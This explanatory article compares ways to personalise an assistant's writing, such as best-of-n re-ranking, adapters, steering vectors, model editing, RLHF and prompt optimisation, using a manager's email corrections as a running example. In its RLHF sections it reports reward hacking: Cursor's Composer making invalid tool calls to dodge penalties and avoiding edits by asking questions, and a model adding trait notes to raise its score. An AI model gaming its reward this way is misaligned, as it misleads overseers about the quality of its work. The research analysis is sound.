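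For each request, Ma and colleagues had a reference text for that user. They scored candidates against it with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Picking the highest-scoring candidate gives the best score any selector could achieve. The available gain is the difference between that score and the score of a single random draft, and it was still growing at 64 candidates on every dataset.

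Four general reward models with seven or eight billion parameters achieved little of this gain. The table shows the best of the four at n = 64.

| Type of text | Datasets | Share of the available gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts | News headlines, paper titles, tweets | 4, 2, 8 |
| Long answers | Arts, lifestyle, society | −5, −5, 0 |
| Explanations | Amazon, Yelp, Google | 23, 6, 11 |

The negative figures mean that the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 was slightly worse than a random one. These models learned what people in general prefer, and most candidates were already fluent and relevant.

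Ma and colleagues then trained a small ranker with between 1 million and 30 million weights. It uses the generator's internal states for the request, the user's profile and the candidate to predict how closely the candidate will match the user's text. For each training request, they generated 64 candidates and calculated each one's overlap with the user's text. One email that a user has corrected can therefore provide labels for 64 drafts.

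The ranker beat all four general models on every dataset. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight reward model on each dataset, which beat the ranker. The 30-million-weight ranker achieved between 45 per cent (tweets) and 94 per cent (Amazon) of the fine-tuned model's gain. Making the ranker larger hardly helped.

The ranker was also much faster. On one graphics card, the large reward models took an average of 2.4 seconds to score 64 candidates. The default ranker, with 2.8 million weights, took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, although the researchers' current software needs another 0.13 seconds to recompute the internal states. Generating the candidates took 0.65 seconds for short texts and about 11 seconds for long answers, so a large pool of long answers is slow to produce even with a fast scorer. The ranker also needs access to internal states, which a closed model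 usually doesn't provide.

These results are good evidence that general reward models are poor at judging individual style, but weaker evidence that users would notice the improvement. The ranker's lead over the best general model was between 0.010 and 0.048 on ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. The experiments used a single random seed and no human judges. ROUGE-L also penalises a good headline that uses different words from the user's. The ranker's choices scored highest on all nine datasets by BLEU, a measure it wasn't trained on, but BLEU also counts shared words.

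Perfect selection also overstates the achievable gain. Among 64 drafts, some will share more words with the reference by luck, and the same user might have chosen other words on another day. No selector could predict this variation. Even the fine-tuned model captured only 22 to 70 per cent of the available gain.

Even the ranker's smallest training set held 690 requests, each from a different person. A company could build such a set from its employees' emails, but the manager alone, at ten a day, would need 14 weeks to produce that many.

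Another experiment casts doubt on whether the score needs to be personal. Ma and colleagues compared their ranker with LoRe, PReF and other personalised reward models on the three explanation datasets. The ranker beat LoRe and PReF on all three without any preference labels from the users it served. When they gave each user someone else's fitted weights, the ROUGE-L scores of the selected texts changed by no more than 0.0008 for any trained method.

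This seems to contradict the ten-point gain that Bose and colleagues found on PRISM, but the candidates in the two tests differed. PRISM users chose between answers from various models, whereas every candidate in Ma's experiment came from one model that had already seen the user's profile. Most of the personalisation had therefore happened before selection. If retrieval already gives the assistant good examples of the manager's emails, a shared score for whether an answer reads like something a user would write may be enough. Personal weights are more likely to help when the candidates differ in ways she cares about.

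Giving an ordinary judge a written description of the user is not enough either. Ma and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe, which infers a description of the user and gives it to a general language model that acts as the judge. It captured only 1 to 2 per cent of the available gain, and the judge did no worse without the description. PLUS may do better because its reward model trains with the summaries and can learn how to use them.

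### Why more candidates can make the result worse

A larger pool is more likely to contain a rare good draft, but also a rare bad one that scores too high. The manager's current weights, (−1.3, −1, 2), reward shorter emails without limit. A five-word email that contains only her request scores 1.94, twice as much as the 80-word version she would send.

Suppose 30 per cent of drafts are good and 2 per cent are fragments like that one. The score ranks fragments first, good drafts second and everything else last. The system returns a good draft only if the pool of n drafts contains at least one good draft and no fragments, which has probability 0.98^n − 0.68^n.

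| Drafts sampled | Chance of a fragment in the pool | Chance of returning a good email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 4 | 8% | 71% |
| 8 | 15% | 81% |
| 16 | 28% | 72% |
| 64 | 73% | 27% |

The system does best with about eight drafts and does worse with 64 than with one, even though the average score of the winning draft keeps rising. This over-optimisation happens without any training, and a developer who monitors only the average score will mistake it for steady progress.

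Ma and colleagues observed a similar decline in practice. When InternLM2-Reward, one of the general reward models, chose from 64 drafts of a paper title, overlap with the user's own title was 0.038 lower than with a single draft.

A score that looks accurate on average can still fail this way. According to a summary by Aminian and colleagues, Huang, Block and colleagues showed in 2025 that best-of-n over-optimises at large n if the score's average error over the frozen model's drafts stays fixed. In the example, fragments add little to that average because they make up only 2 per cent of drafts, but a large pool usually contains one, which then gets the highest score and is selected.

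Aminian and colleagues derive a different bound, which uses the score's worst error on any answer. The shortfall is how much less true reward best-of-n achieves than the best possible answer:

shortfall ≤ e × (√C₁ + √C₂) + 2R × √( ½ log( 1 + (C₁ − 1)/n ) )

Here e is the largest scoring error, and R is the highest possible reward. C₁ is one divided by the probability that the frozen model writes an answer with the top score, and C₂ is the same quantity for the truly best answers. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n, so sampling more drafts can't make up for a faulty score.

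The formula is too loose for choosing n. In the example, if the fragments have a true reward of 0 and a score of 1, the first term alone is about 8.9, although the shortfall can't exceed 1.

**Soft best-of-n** is one remedy. It chooses among the candidates at random, with each candidate's probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the manager's three drafts, with λ at 1, it would choose C 64 per cent of the time, B 22 per cent and A 14 per cent. A moderate λ limits the damage from an overrated draft, but the system also chooses the best draft less often when the scores are right.

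Aminian and colleagues tested this on a one-billion-parameter language model with prompts that try to provoke harmful answers, and used another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. This was a small test with one generator, so it illustrates the theory, but a developer can't use it to choose λ.

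For the manager's assistant, it would be simpler to fix the score directly. The developer could score drafts by their distance from 90 words instead of by length, so that a five-word email no longer ranks first, and discard drafts that lack a greeting or a reason for the request. These changes only fix faults that someone has noticed. Limiting n also protects against unnoticed faults, and a modest pool may work almost as well as a large one. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the ranker's gains on short texts levelled off at 16 to 32 candidates. A developer can look for the right pool size by replaying saved requests with different sizes and measuring how far each top-ranked draft is from the email the manager finally sent.

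## Small changes to the model's weights and activations

A developer can try changing the model slightly to get emails that it almost never writes, which re-ranking can't return, or to capture a style that the manager recognises but can't describe in a rule. An adapter adds a small set of trainable weights, a steering vector shifts the model's internal activations as it writes, and model editing alters a few existing weights to change a single fact. All three need more access to the model than a text-only service gives.

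### Low-rank adapters

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights, and it turns a list x of 4,096 activations into another list of the same length. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, freezes this matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

At rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Each has 32,768 weights, so the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent of the number in W. A condenses the 4,096 activations into eight numbers and B expands them again, so the adapter's output depends on only eight features of its input. In a model with 128 such matrices, the adapters would have 8.4 million weights and take up about 17 megabytes.

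To train an adapter on the manager's corrections, the developer runs each logged request through the model and adjusts A and B to make her final email more probable. Nobody has to describe how she writes, but the adapter will also copy any faults she left in the email. Training can also help when the model writes a suitable email too rarely for best-of-n to find one.

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) proposed OPPU, a method that trains one adapter per user. All users share the same frozen model, and the system loads the adapter of the user making the request. The input can still include retrieved texts or a written profile. The drawback is that each user needs a separate training run, often on very little data.

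### Generating an adapter from a few texts

A hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the weights of another network, avoids these separate runs. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes one that turns a user's profile or history directly into an adapter, including for users who were not in its training data.

*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for phones, which can run a small language model but usually can't train one. The phone's model reads up to eight of the user's texts and condenses them into one list of numbers. Small networks then convert that list into the matrices A and B. To train the hypernetwork, the researchers generated an adapter from some of a person's texts and measured how well the model with that adapter predicted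 the person's other texts. For Amazon reviews, they used texts from 14,745 people.

The table shows results for new users, using the one-billion-weight Gemma 3 model and rank-4 adapters. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with the user's own text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The percentages are the share of users whose scores were higher than with one adapter shared by everybody.

| Method | Amazon reviews, ROUGE-1 | Users better off (%) | Reddit posts, ROUGE-1 | Users better off (%) |
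|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.1 | – | 22.9 | – |
| Shared adapter | 33.1 | – | 26.7 | – |
| Shared adapter, user's texts in the input | 32.6 | 37 | 23.1 | 3 |
| Adapter trained for each user | 33.3 | 60 | 26.8 | 60 |
| Generated adapter | 34.1 | 77 | 27.7 | 79 |

On reviews, the shared adapter improved the score by ten points, and personalisation added only one more. That extra point does seem to come from fitting the adapter to the user, because when the researchers generated each adapter from a different user's texts, the score fell to 31.9, below that of the shared adapter. The adapters trained for each user had little chance to do well, since each was trained on only eight texts for two steps.

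The ranking changes when the methods are judged by whether they raise the probability the model assigns to a user's actual reviews. Putting the user's texts in the input raised it for 98 per cent of users, compared with 40 per cent for the generated adapter. A hypernetwork trained differently did well on both measures, with a ROUGE-1 score of 34.0 and higher probabilities for 98 per cent of users. No person judged the outputs, so it isn't clear which measure better reflects what users would prefer.

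These experiments used finished texts by real people, not corrections. Augenstein and colleagues also expect the method to serve unusual users badly, because it relies on their resemblance to people in the training data. If the manager's taste is unusual, she would probably need an adapter trained on her own emails. We don't know how many corrections that would take.

An adapter affects every request unless the system switches it off, so one trained on brisk supplier emails could also make a condolence letter brisk. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. To remove a single correction, the developer has to delete it from the log and retrain the adapter, or generate a new one from the remaining texts. The developer normally has to make a new adapter if the underlying model changes, too.

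### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes no weights. The developer runs a rejected answer and a preferred answer through the model and records the activations h at the same layer for both. Averaging the differences over n pairs gives a direction v, which the software adds to the activations while the model writes:

v = (1/n) × Σ ( h(preferred) − h(rejected) )

h := h + αv

Suppose there are three activations instead of thousands. The manager's first edit changes them from (1, 4, 2) to (3, 4, 1), and her second changes them from (0, 3, 5) to (2, 3, 6). The differences are (2, 0, −1) and (2, 0, 1), which average to (2, 0, 0). The change common to both edits remains, while the changes specific to each email cancel out. The software multiplies this average by α, which sets the strength of the adjustment, so with α at 0.5 it adds (1, 0, 0).

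The manager's drafts and edited emails already form suitable pairs. *SteerX* (2025) similarly compares a user's own texts with neutral versions written by a model. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the assistant's first reply in a conversation with a reply it gave after feedback such as "make it shorter", and averages the differences across the user's conversations.

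A language model played 40 users based on public LinkedIn profiles and held 60 conversations as each of them. The researchers then tested each user's vector on ten new topics. A second model, which saw the user's profile, chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers converted these choices to Elo ratings. With the best settings, steering raised the rating of Qwen3-8B from 1,364 to 1,605, which means the steered model would win about 80 per cent of direct comparisons with the unsteered one.

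Much of this improvement may not come from tailoring the vector to each user. In a test on five users, each user's own vector rated only 32 to 72 points higher than vectors from other users, equivalent to winning 55 to 60 per cent of comparisons. The profiles covered careers and didn't mention preferences about answers, so both the simulated user and the judge had to guess those preferences. No real person gave feedback or rated the results.

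### How reliably steering works

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering vectors for 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built a separate vector for each preference from answers the same model had written with and without that preference. They then searched for the layer and strength that expressed the preference most clearly while keeping the text coherent.

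Steering worked best for preferences that affect a whole text, such as formal tone, bullet points or a step-by-step structure. It worked poorly for rhyme, screenplay format and if-then sentences. Many vectors tuned on short general questions had less effect on emails and summaries, though the researchers scored those tasks differently, which may explain some of the drop.

Combining two vectors reduced the average expression of the preferences by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with using each vector alone, depending on the model and the method of combination. The methods that best preserved the preferences in Llama's text also made it incoherent. With four vectors, most methods produced text that showed no sign of the preferences or even showed their opposites. Separate vectors for the manager's preferences on length, punctuation and order could therefore easily interfere with each other.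 A single vector averaged from her edits avoids this problem, but it can't make exceptions, such as keeping the background in summaries for the director.

An average can also hide drafts that steering made worse. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often a vector pushes the model in the wrong direction. A developer can do something similar by generating drafts for saved requests with and without steering, then counting how often the steered draft is further from the manager's final version.

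Steering is most promising for a general tone that she can't put into words. The evidence is weaker for answers the model almost never samples, since the traits it failed on were often ones models rarely produce. Too large an α makes the text incoherent, but setting it to zero immediately restores the original behaviour. To withdraw a single correction, the developer can leave that pair out and recalculate the average. A new model needs new vectors, because the old ones were computed from the old model's activations.

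### Editing a single fact

An assistant may keep naming a supplier's former chief executive because the model learned that name in pretraining. Model editing tries to change the weights so that the model gives the current name even when no rule or retrieved note in the input mentions it.

ROME, published in 2022, edits one fact at a time, and MEMIT extended the approach to thousands in 2023. Both treat certain layers as a memory that maps a key to a value. The key k is the list of activations at the last token of the subject's name. The software finds a value v that would make the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix W so that k produces v. The simplest change that does this is

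new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

This also changes the output for other keys that overlap with k. If k is (2, 0), a reworded question about the chief executive might have the key (1.8, 0.4) and receive 90 per cent of the change, as it should. A question about another company might have the key (0.4, 2) and receive 20 per cent of the change, even though the correction is unrelated to it. ROME and MEMIT reduce this spillover by using a large sample of existing keys and choosing an edit that alters their outputs as little as possible.

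### What happens to related facts

A new fact should change some related answers and leave others alone. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates this with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 such edits. It compares its own method with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts changes to directions that existing keys don't use. The examples below come from the first paper and the scores from the second.

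| What should happen | Example | MEMIT (%) | AlphaEdit (%) | SUIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the new answer apply | Profession of Prince's sibling | 26 | 48 | 50 |
| The edit works for an indirect description | Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The edit works for another name | Sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | Mother of Prince | 22 | 60 | 50 |

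The scores of exactly 0 and 100 may rest on few questions, but the overall weakness has been reported before. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) says that in the study that introduced this test, weight-editing methods handled fewer than half of the related facts correctly, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

Newer methods handle related facts better but require more information. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4 per cent improvement over the best earlier method on questions that combine several facts. However, its method was given a list of the other facts that had to change with each edit, which a manager who corrects one name won't supply. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead describes training the model on stories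 containing the new fact and on questions that require reasoning with it. Earlier edits faded only modestly over five batches, but this method requires much more training than changing one matrix.

### After hundreds or thousands of edits

Corrections arrive one at a time, so each new edit usually starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied 10,000 edits this way. Methods that did not account for earlier edits typically deteriorated after a few hundred. AlphaEdit, which does account for them, lasted longer, but by 2,000 edits both its success rate and the model's general language ability had fallen sharply.

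The researchers trace this to growth in the weights. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the total change grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of edits t. Taking earlier edits into account limits it to a multiple of 1 + log t, which is about 10 after 10,000 edits. Their method limits the total change to an amount that doesn't depend on t. It keeps the original weights and running totals for all edits, then calculates what the weights would be if every edit had arrived at once.

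The table shows how this method performed on Qwen3-8B with two standard collections of facts, CounterFact and ZsRE. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the original question | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| New answer to a reworded question | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
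| Old answer kept for an unrelated question | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

The method clearly prevents collapse, and most of the edits last. But on CounterFact, about half of them fail when the question is reworded. The scores for unrelated questions are also very low, although we can't tell how much of this the edits caused without a score for the unedited model.

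Other experiments found problems after far fewer edits. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which tested medical facts, a LoRA adapter's accuracy fell almost to zero after 50 to 100 updates. MEMIT also deteriorated quickly, while AlphaEdit kept a moderate level of accuracy. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested whether edited models could still use new facts while following instructions. Its own method scored 67.3 per cent on Llama after 20 edits and 59.2 per cent after 40. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found sharp drops in performance by 50 edits in models that process images and text.

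By contrast, *HiEdit* (2026) shows examples of edits that still work after 20,000 updates, though selected examples can't show how often this happens. The number of edits a model can take depends on the method and on whether the test requires a short fact or something harder, so any single figure may mislead. These benchmarks also use facts chosen by researchers, so they don't show how well editing repairs the errors that users report.

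To undo an edit made by ordinary successive editing, the developer has to restore a copy of the weights saved before that edit and redo every later one. The method from Liu and colleagues should make this easier, because each edit adds separate terms to the running totals. A developer who saved those terms could subtract them and recalculate the weights. The calculation is exact only if edits to one layer don't affect those in another.

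For most factual corrections, retrieval is the better choice. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) found that, on a large set of real factual updates, retrieval performed far better than specialised editing methods, though it used more computation per answer. Even ordinary LoRA training, with the adapters merged over time, outperformed the editing methods with the same computation per answer. The developer should put the name of the supplier's new chief executive in the store of retrieved notes, where the manager can see it and change it when the supplier appoints someone else.

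## How full RLHF compares in data, cost and effect

Full RLHF usually produces one model for all users, while an adapter or a steering vector can serve one person. The expense of full RLHF is therefore easier to justify when many users would make the same correction. Any mistake in the training also affects every user.

### How many judgements each method needs

To train InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI had around 40 contractors rank answers to about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt supplied 6 to 36 comparisons, and the whole set between 200,000 and 1.2 million. Pairs from the same ranking contain much of the same information, so they are worth less than the same number of separate judgements. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

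Later preference sets are larger still, but language models do much of the labelling. Skywork's SynPref-40M, from 2025, has 40 million pairs, of which the company used 26 million to train its reward models. In RLTHF, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, a language model labels everything and people review only the cases it probably got wrong. The researchers reported that this matched full human labelling with 6 to 7 per cent of the human effort.

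Smaller runs can also work when the goal is narrow. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes using about 18,000 samples to teach a seven-billion-parameter model to fit its answers to a written user profile. Fine-tuning on good answers raised its win rate against GPT-4o from 31.2 to 38.5 per cent, and DPO raised it to 37.6. Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model reached 53.1 per cent, but the model also learned to add a short note naming the user's traits, which earned a higher score without improving the answer much. The win rate reached 64.1 per cent when the researchers used a reward model that writes critiques, had the model revise its answers accordingly, and trained on both versions. Language models supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show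 how many corrections from real users would have the same effect.

One manager's edits are nowhere near 18,000. A rough statistical rule explains why some methods can still learn from them:

error ≈ √(d/m)

The typical error in the estimated parameters is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where d is the number of free parameters and m is the number of noisy comparisons. Each parameter's estimate has a variance of roughly 1/m, so the variances of d parameters add up to about d/m, and the square root gives the typical error. This rule omits a constant that depends on the noise and the scale of the features, so it is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting accuracy.

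For an error of 0.5, the rule gives 12 comparisons for the manager's three feature weights (length, exclamation marks and the position of the request) and 16,384 for a score with a separate weight on each of 4,096 features. Halving the error quadruples both numbers. LoRe and PReF need only about four to ten judgements from a new user because other people's comparisons have already determined everything except a few mixing weights.

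The rule fails if d counts every weight in a large network, because it would then require billions of comparisons, far more than InstructGPT needed. Pretraining has already given the network useful features, so the comparisons have much less left to determine. Reward models still need a minimum number of comparisons, however. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. At ten edits a day, the manager would need 200 working days to produce that many.

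The table compares the methods, using figures from the tests described so far where available. The tests had different goals, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Method | Corrections needed from the user | Other people's data | Extra cost per answer | Delay | Undoing one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 1 | None | A longer input, plus any checks and repairs | Next request | Delete the rule |
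| Retrieval | 1, if a similar request comes up | None | A search and a longer input | Next request | Delete the entry and any copies |
| Re-ranking with the user's own weights | A few per feature | None | n drafts instead of one | Next request | Recalculate the weights |
| Re-ranking with shared scores | About 4 to 50 | 20 to several hundred people | n drafts and a reward model | Next request, once the shared scores exist | Refit the user's weights |
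| Steering vector | 60 conversations in one test | None | Almost none | One recalculation | Leave out the pair and average again |
| Generated adapter | Up to 8 texts | Thousands of people | Almost none | Short, once the hypernetwork exists | Generate it again without that text |
| Adapter trained for one user | Unknown | None | Almost none | One training run | Retrain the adapter |
| Editing a fact | 1 per fact | None | None | One calculation | Usually restore older weights and redo later edits |
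| Full RLHF | One user's corrections barely count | Tens of thousands to millions of comparisons | None | Hours to months | Retrain, or restore the whole earlier model |

### Training on users' real reactions

The comparisons behind InstructGPT and Llama 2 came from paid annotators. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, instead trains its coding model, Composer, on what users do with its work. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle with five steps:

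1. The editor records how users respond to the current model.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Engineers run the new version on test suites to look for regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The speed also matters for training, because users need to be reacting to the model being trained or one very close to it. Older data would correct mistakes the model no longer makes and increase the risk of over-optimisation. Even fresh data is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

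Cursor tested the result by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. Comparing live users is a good design, but Cursor reports no sample sizes or margins of error, and nobody outside the company has checked the figures. An edit can also survive because the user never looked at it closely, as suggested by the higher rate of vulnerabilities that Baumann and colleagues found in code written by agents.

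Cursor also found two gaps in the reward during training. It originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed terminal command. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts earned no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. It made fewer and fewer edits until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

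If training rewarded the manager's assistant only for drafts she didn't edit, it could easily learn to ask "What tone would you like?" instead of writing a draft she might edit. A rule or a stored example wouldn't create this incentive, because neither involves thousands of attempts to raise a score.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested a similar idea on past conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. A language model classified 26.5 per cent of user messages as repeat requests that contained feedback, and only 1.25 per cent as praise. After filtering, the training data for one method came from 1,268 users, most of whom contributed only a few conversations.

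One method rewrites an answer using the user's next message, then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The other generates 64 answers to a request and scores them with a reward model that takes into account a short profile inferred from the user's earlier conversations. It then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Both methods use DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so neither is standard RLHF, but both change the weights of a shared model.

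The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones, for 100 users whose profiles the judge could see.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Win rate with the user's profile in the input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| A reward model that ignores the profile | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0 | 54.9 |
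| A reward model that uses the profile | 51.3 | 52.5 |

Adding a profile to the untrained model's input didn't help, while training helped a lot. But most of the gain from training had little to do with what users said. Training on rewrites raised the win rate by 13.8 points when the rewriter ignored the feedback, and using the feedback added another 5.7. On two standard benchmarks, the feedback added about one point or less. Users' complaints seem to help most with the kind of conversation they came from, which may explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi found them to be of mixed value for training.

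In a small study, ten participants preferred the trained models to the original Llama about 73 per cent of the time, though they were judging on behalf of other users. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its answers in the training data with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. A complaint that an answer was too short might therefore be paired with an answer of a different length.

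With the same amount of data, the 1,268 users produced a better model than ten users with many conversations each. A quality filter, which removed rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, raised the gain on the user test from 2.5 points to 23.4. Jin and colleagues count feedback that departs from common expectations as one kind of noise. That is sensible for a shared model, but the manager's assistant may need to learn exactly those unusual preferences.

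### Choosing with a reward model or training against it

Re-ranking and RLHF can use the same reward model. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the two methods, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to avoid their cost. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preference labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking how the gold model scored them.

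They described the gold score by two curves. With D standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model,

best-of-n: D × (a − b × D)

reinforcement learning: D × (a − b × log D)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. In both formulas, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at D = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at D = exp(a/b − 1).

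With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.0 with about 150 drafts. It is already 0.90 with 16 drafts, and it falls back to 0.66 with 60,000. This example illustrates how a modest pool can get most of the benefit and a very large one can lose part of it.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than re-ranking did for the same gain, so the two can't be compared fairly at equal KL divergence. At equal gains in the small model's score, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first but eventually reached a higher peak. The gold score fell for both methods as optimization continued. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, and worked much like stopping training early, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that this might depend on their settings.

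Later work has found more than a single rise and fall in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking through weights, selection and prompts. It cites an analysis of best-of-n by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall before it rises, depending on where the score is wrong. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so sampling more drafts does no harm.

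Wahi also argues that we can't tell which method is more vulnerable from how far each moves from the starting model. A small shift can be harmful if it favours an error that was already common. Unlike selection, training can in practice make a very rare answer common. This helps when the manager wants the rare answer and hurts when that answer is a loophole in the score.

A developer can combine the two by sampling many answers, keeping the good ones and fine-tuning on them. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared this approach with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO did better by 10.9 percentage points on a chosen set of prompts. Repeating the sampling and fine-tuning three times, with fresh answers from the updated model, closed 3.2 points of that gap. The experiment used one base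 model and one family of artificial tasks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to emails. The result suggests that fine-tuning on the winners of best-of-n is not a full substitute for reinforcement learning.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

Reinforcement learning usually reduces each attempt to a number. A prompt optimiser can use the words as well. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a system that leaves the weights alone and improves the instructions by trial and error:

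1. Choose a prompt from the current pool and run it on a few tasks.
2. Collect the scores, along with any text that explains them, such as an error message or a list of failed requirements.
3. Ask a language model to read the prompt, the attempts and the feedback, then rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same tasks. If it does better, add it to the pool and score it on a larger validation set.
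5. Repeat, choosing among the prompts that are the best on at least one validation task.

The last step keeps a prompt that handles a few unusual cases well, even if its average score is mediocre. In an experiment on four of the tasks, GEPA's method gained 12 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6 for always revising the prompt with the best average score.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one attempt at the task, including the scoring.

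| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Protecting private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
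| Mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five tasks, with about a sixth as many rollouts on average. Its lead was clearest on tasks where a good instruction can explain the procedure, such as searching for a document that the first search missed. GRPO scored higher on AIME, a mathematics competition, but the gap was only about two problems out of 30. GRPO trained an adapter, but training all the weights gave a similar result.

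GEPA used most of its rollouts to choose between prompts and learned from only 79 to 737 per task. One manager could make that many edits in a few months, but the comparison is not exact, because in these tests a program could score each new attempt using a known answer or a fixed set of requirements. The manager would have to read every trial draft herself, unless the developer replayed her old requests and measured how much each draft differed from the email she sent. Agrawal and colleagues note that the same process could use written explanations from people, so GEPA could learn from a comment such as "too long for him" in a way that GRPO can't.

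Later studies give prompts a smaller role. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. The study ran reinforcement learning until it levelled off or reached 1,500 steps, which may have given it a better chance than in the earlier comparison. Alternating between prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning worked best. The table shows the accuracy each run was approaching, estimated from a fitted curve.

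| Task | Reinforcement learning alone (%) | Combined with GEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| Mathematics | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| Checking claims, hard version | 17.3 | 25.0 |

The researchers then tested the prompts and weights from the combined training separately. On the hard claims, the trained weights alone scored 11.6 per cent, the evolved prompts alone 10.6 per cent, and both together 21.2 per cent. In mathematics, almost all the improvement came from the weights. This fits the earlier point that a rule can state a convention but can't supply a skill.

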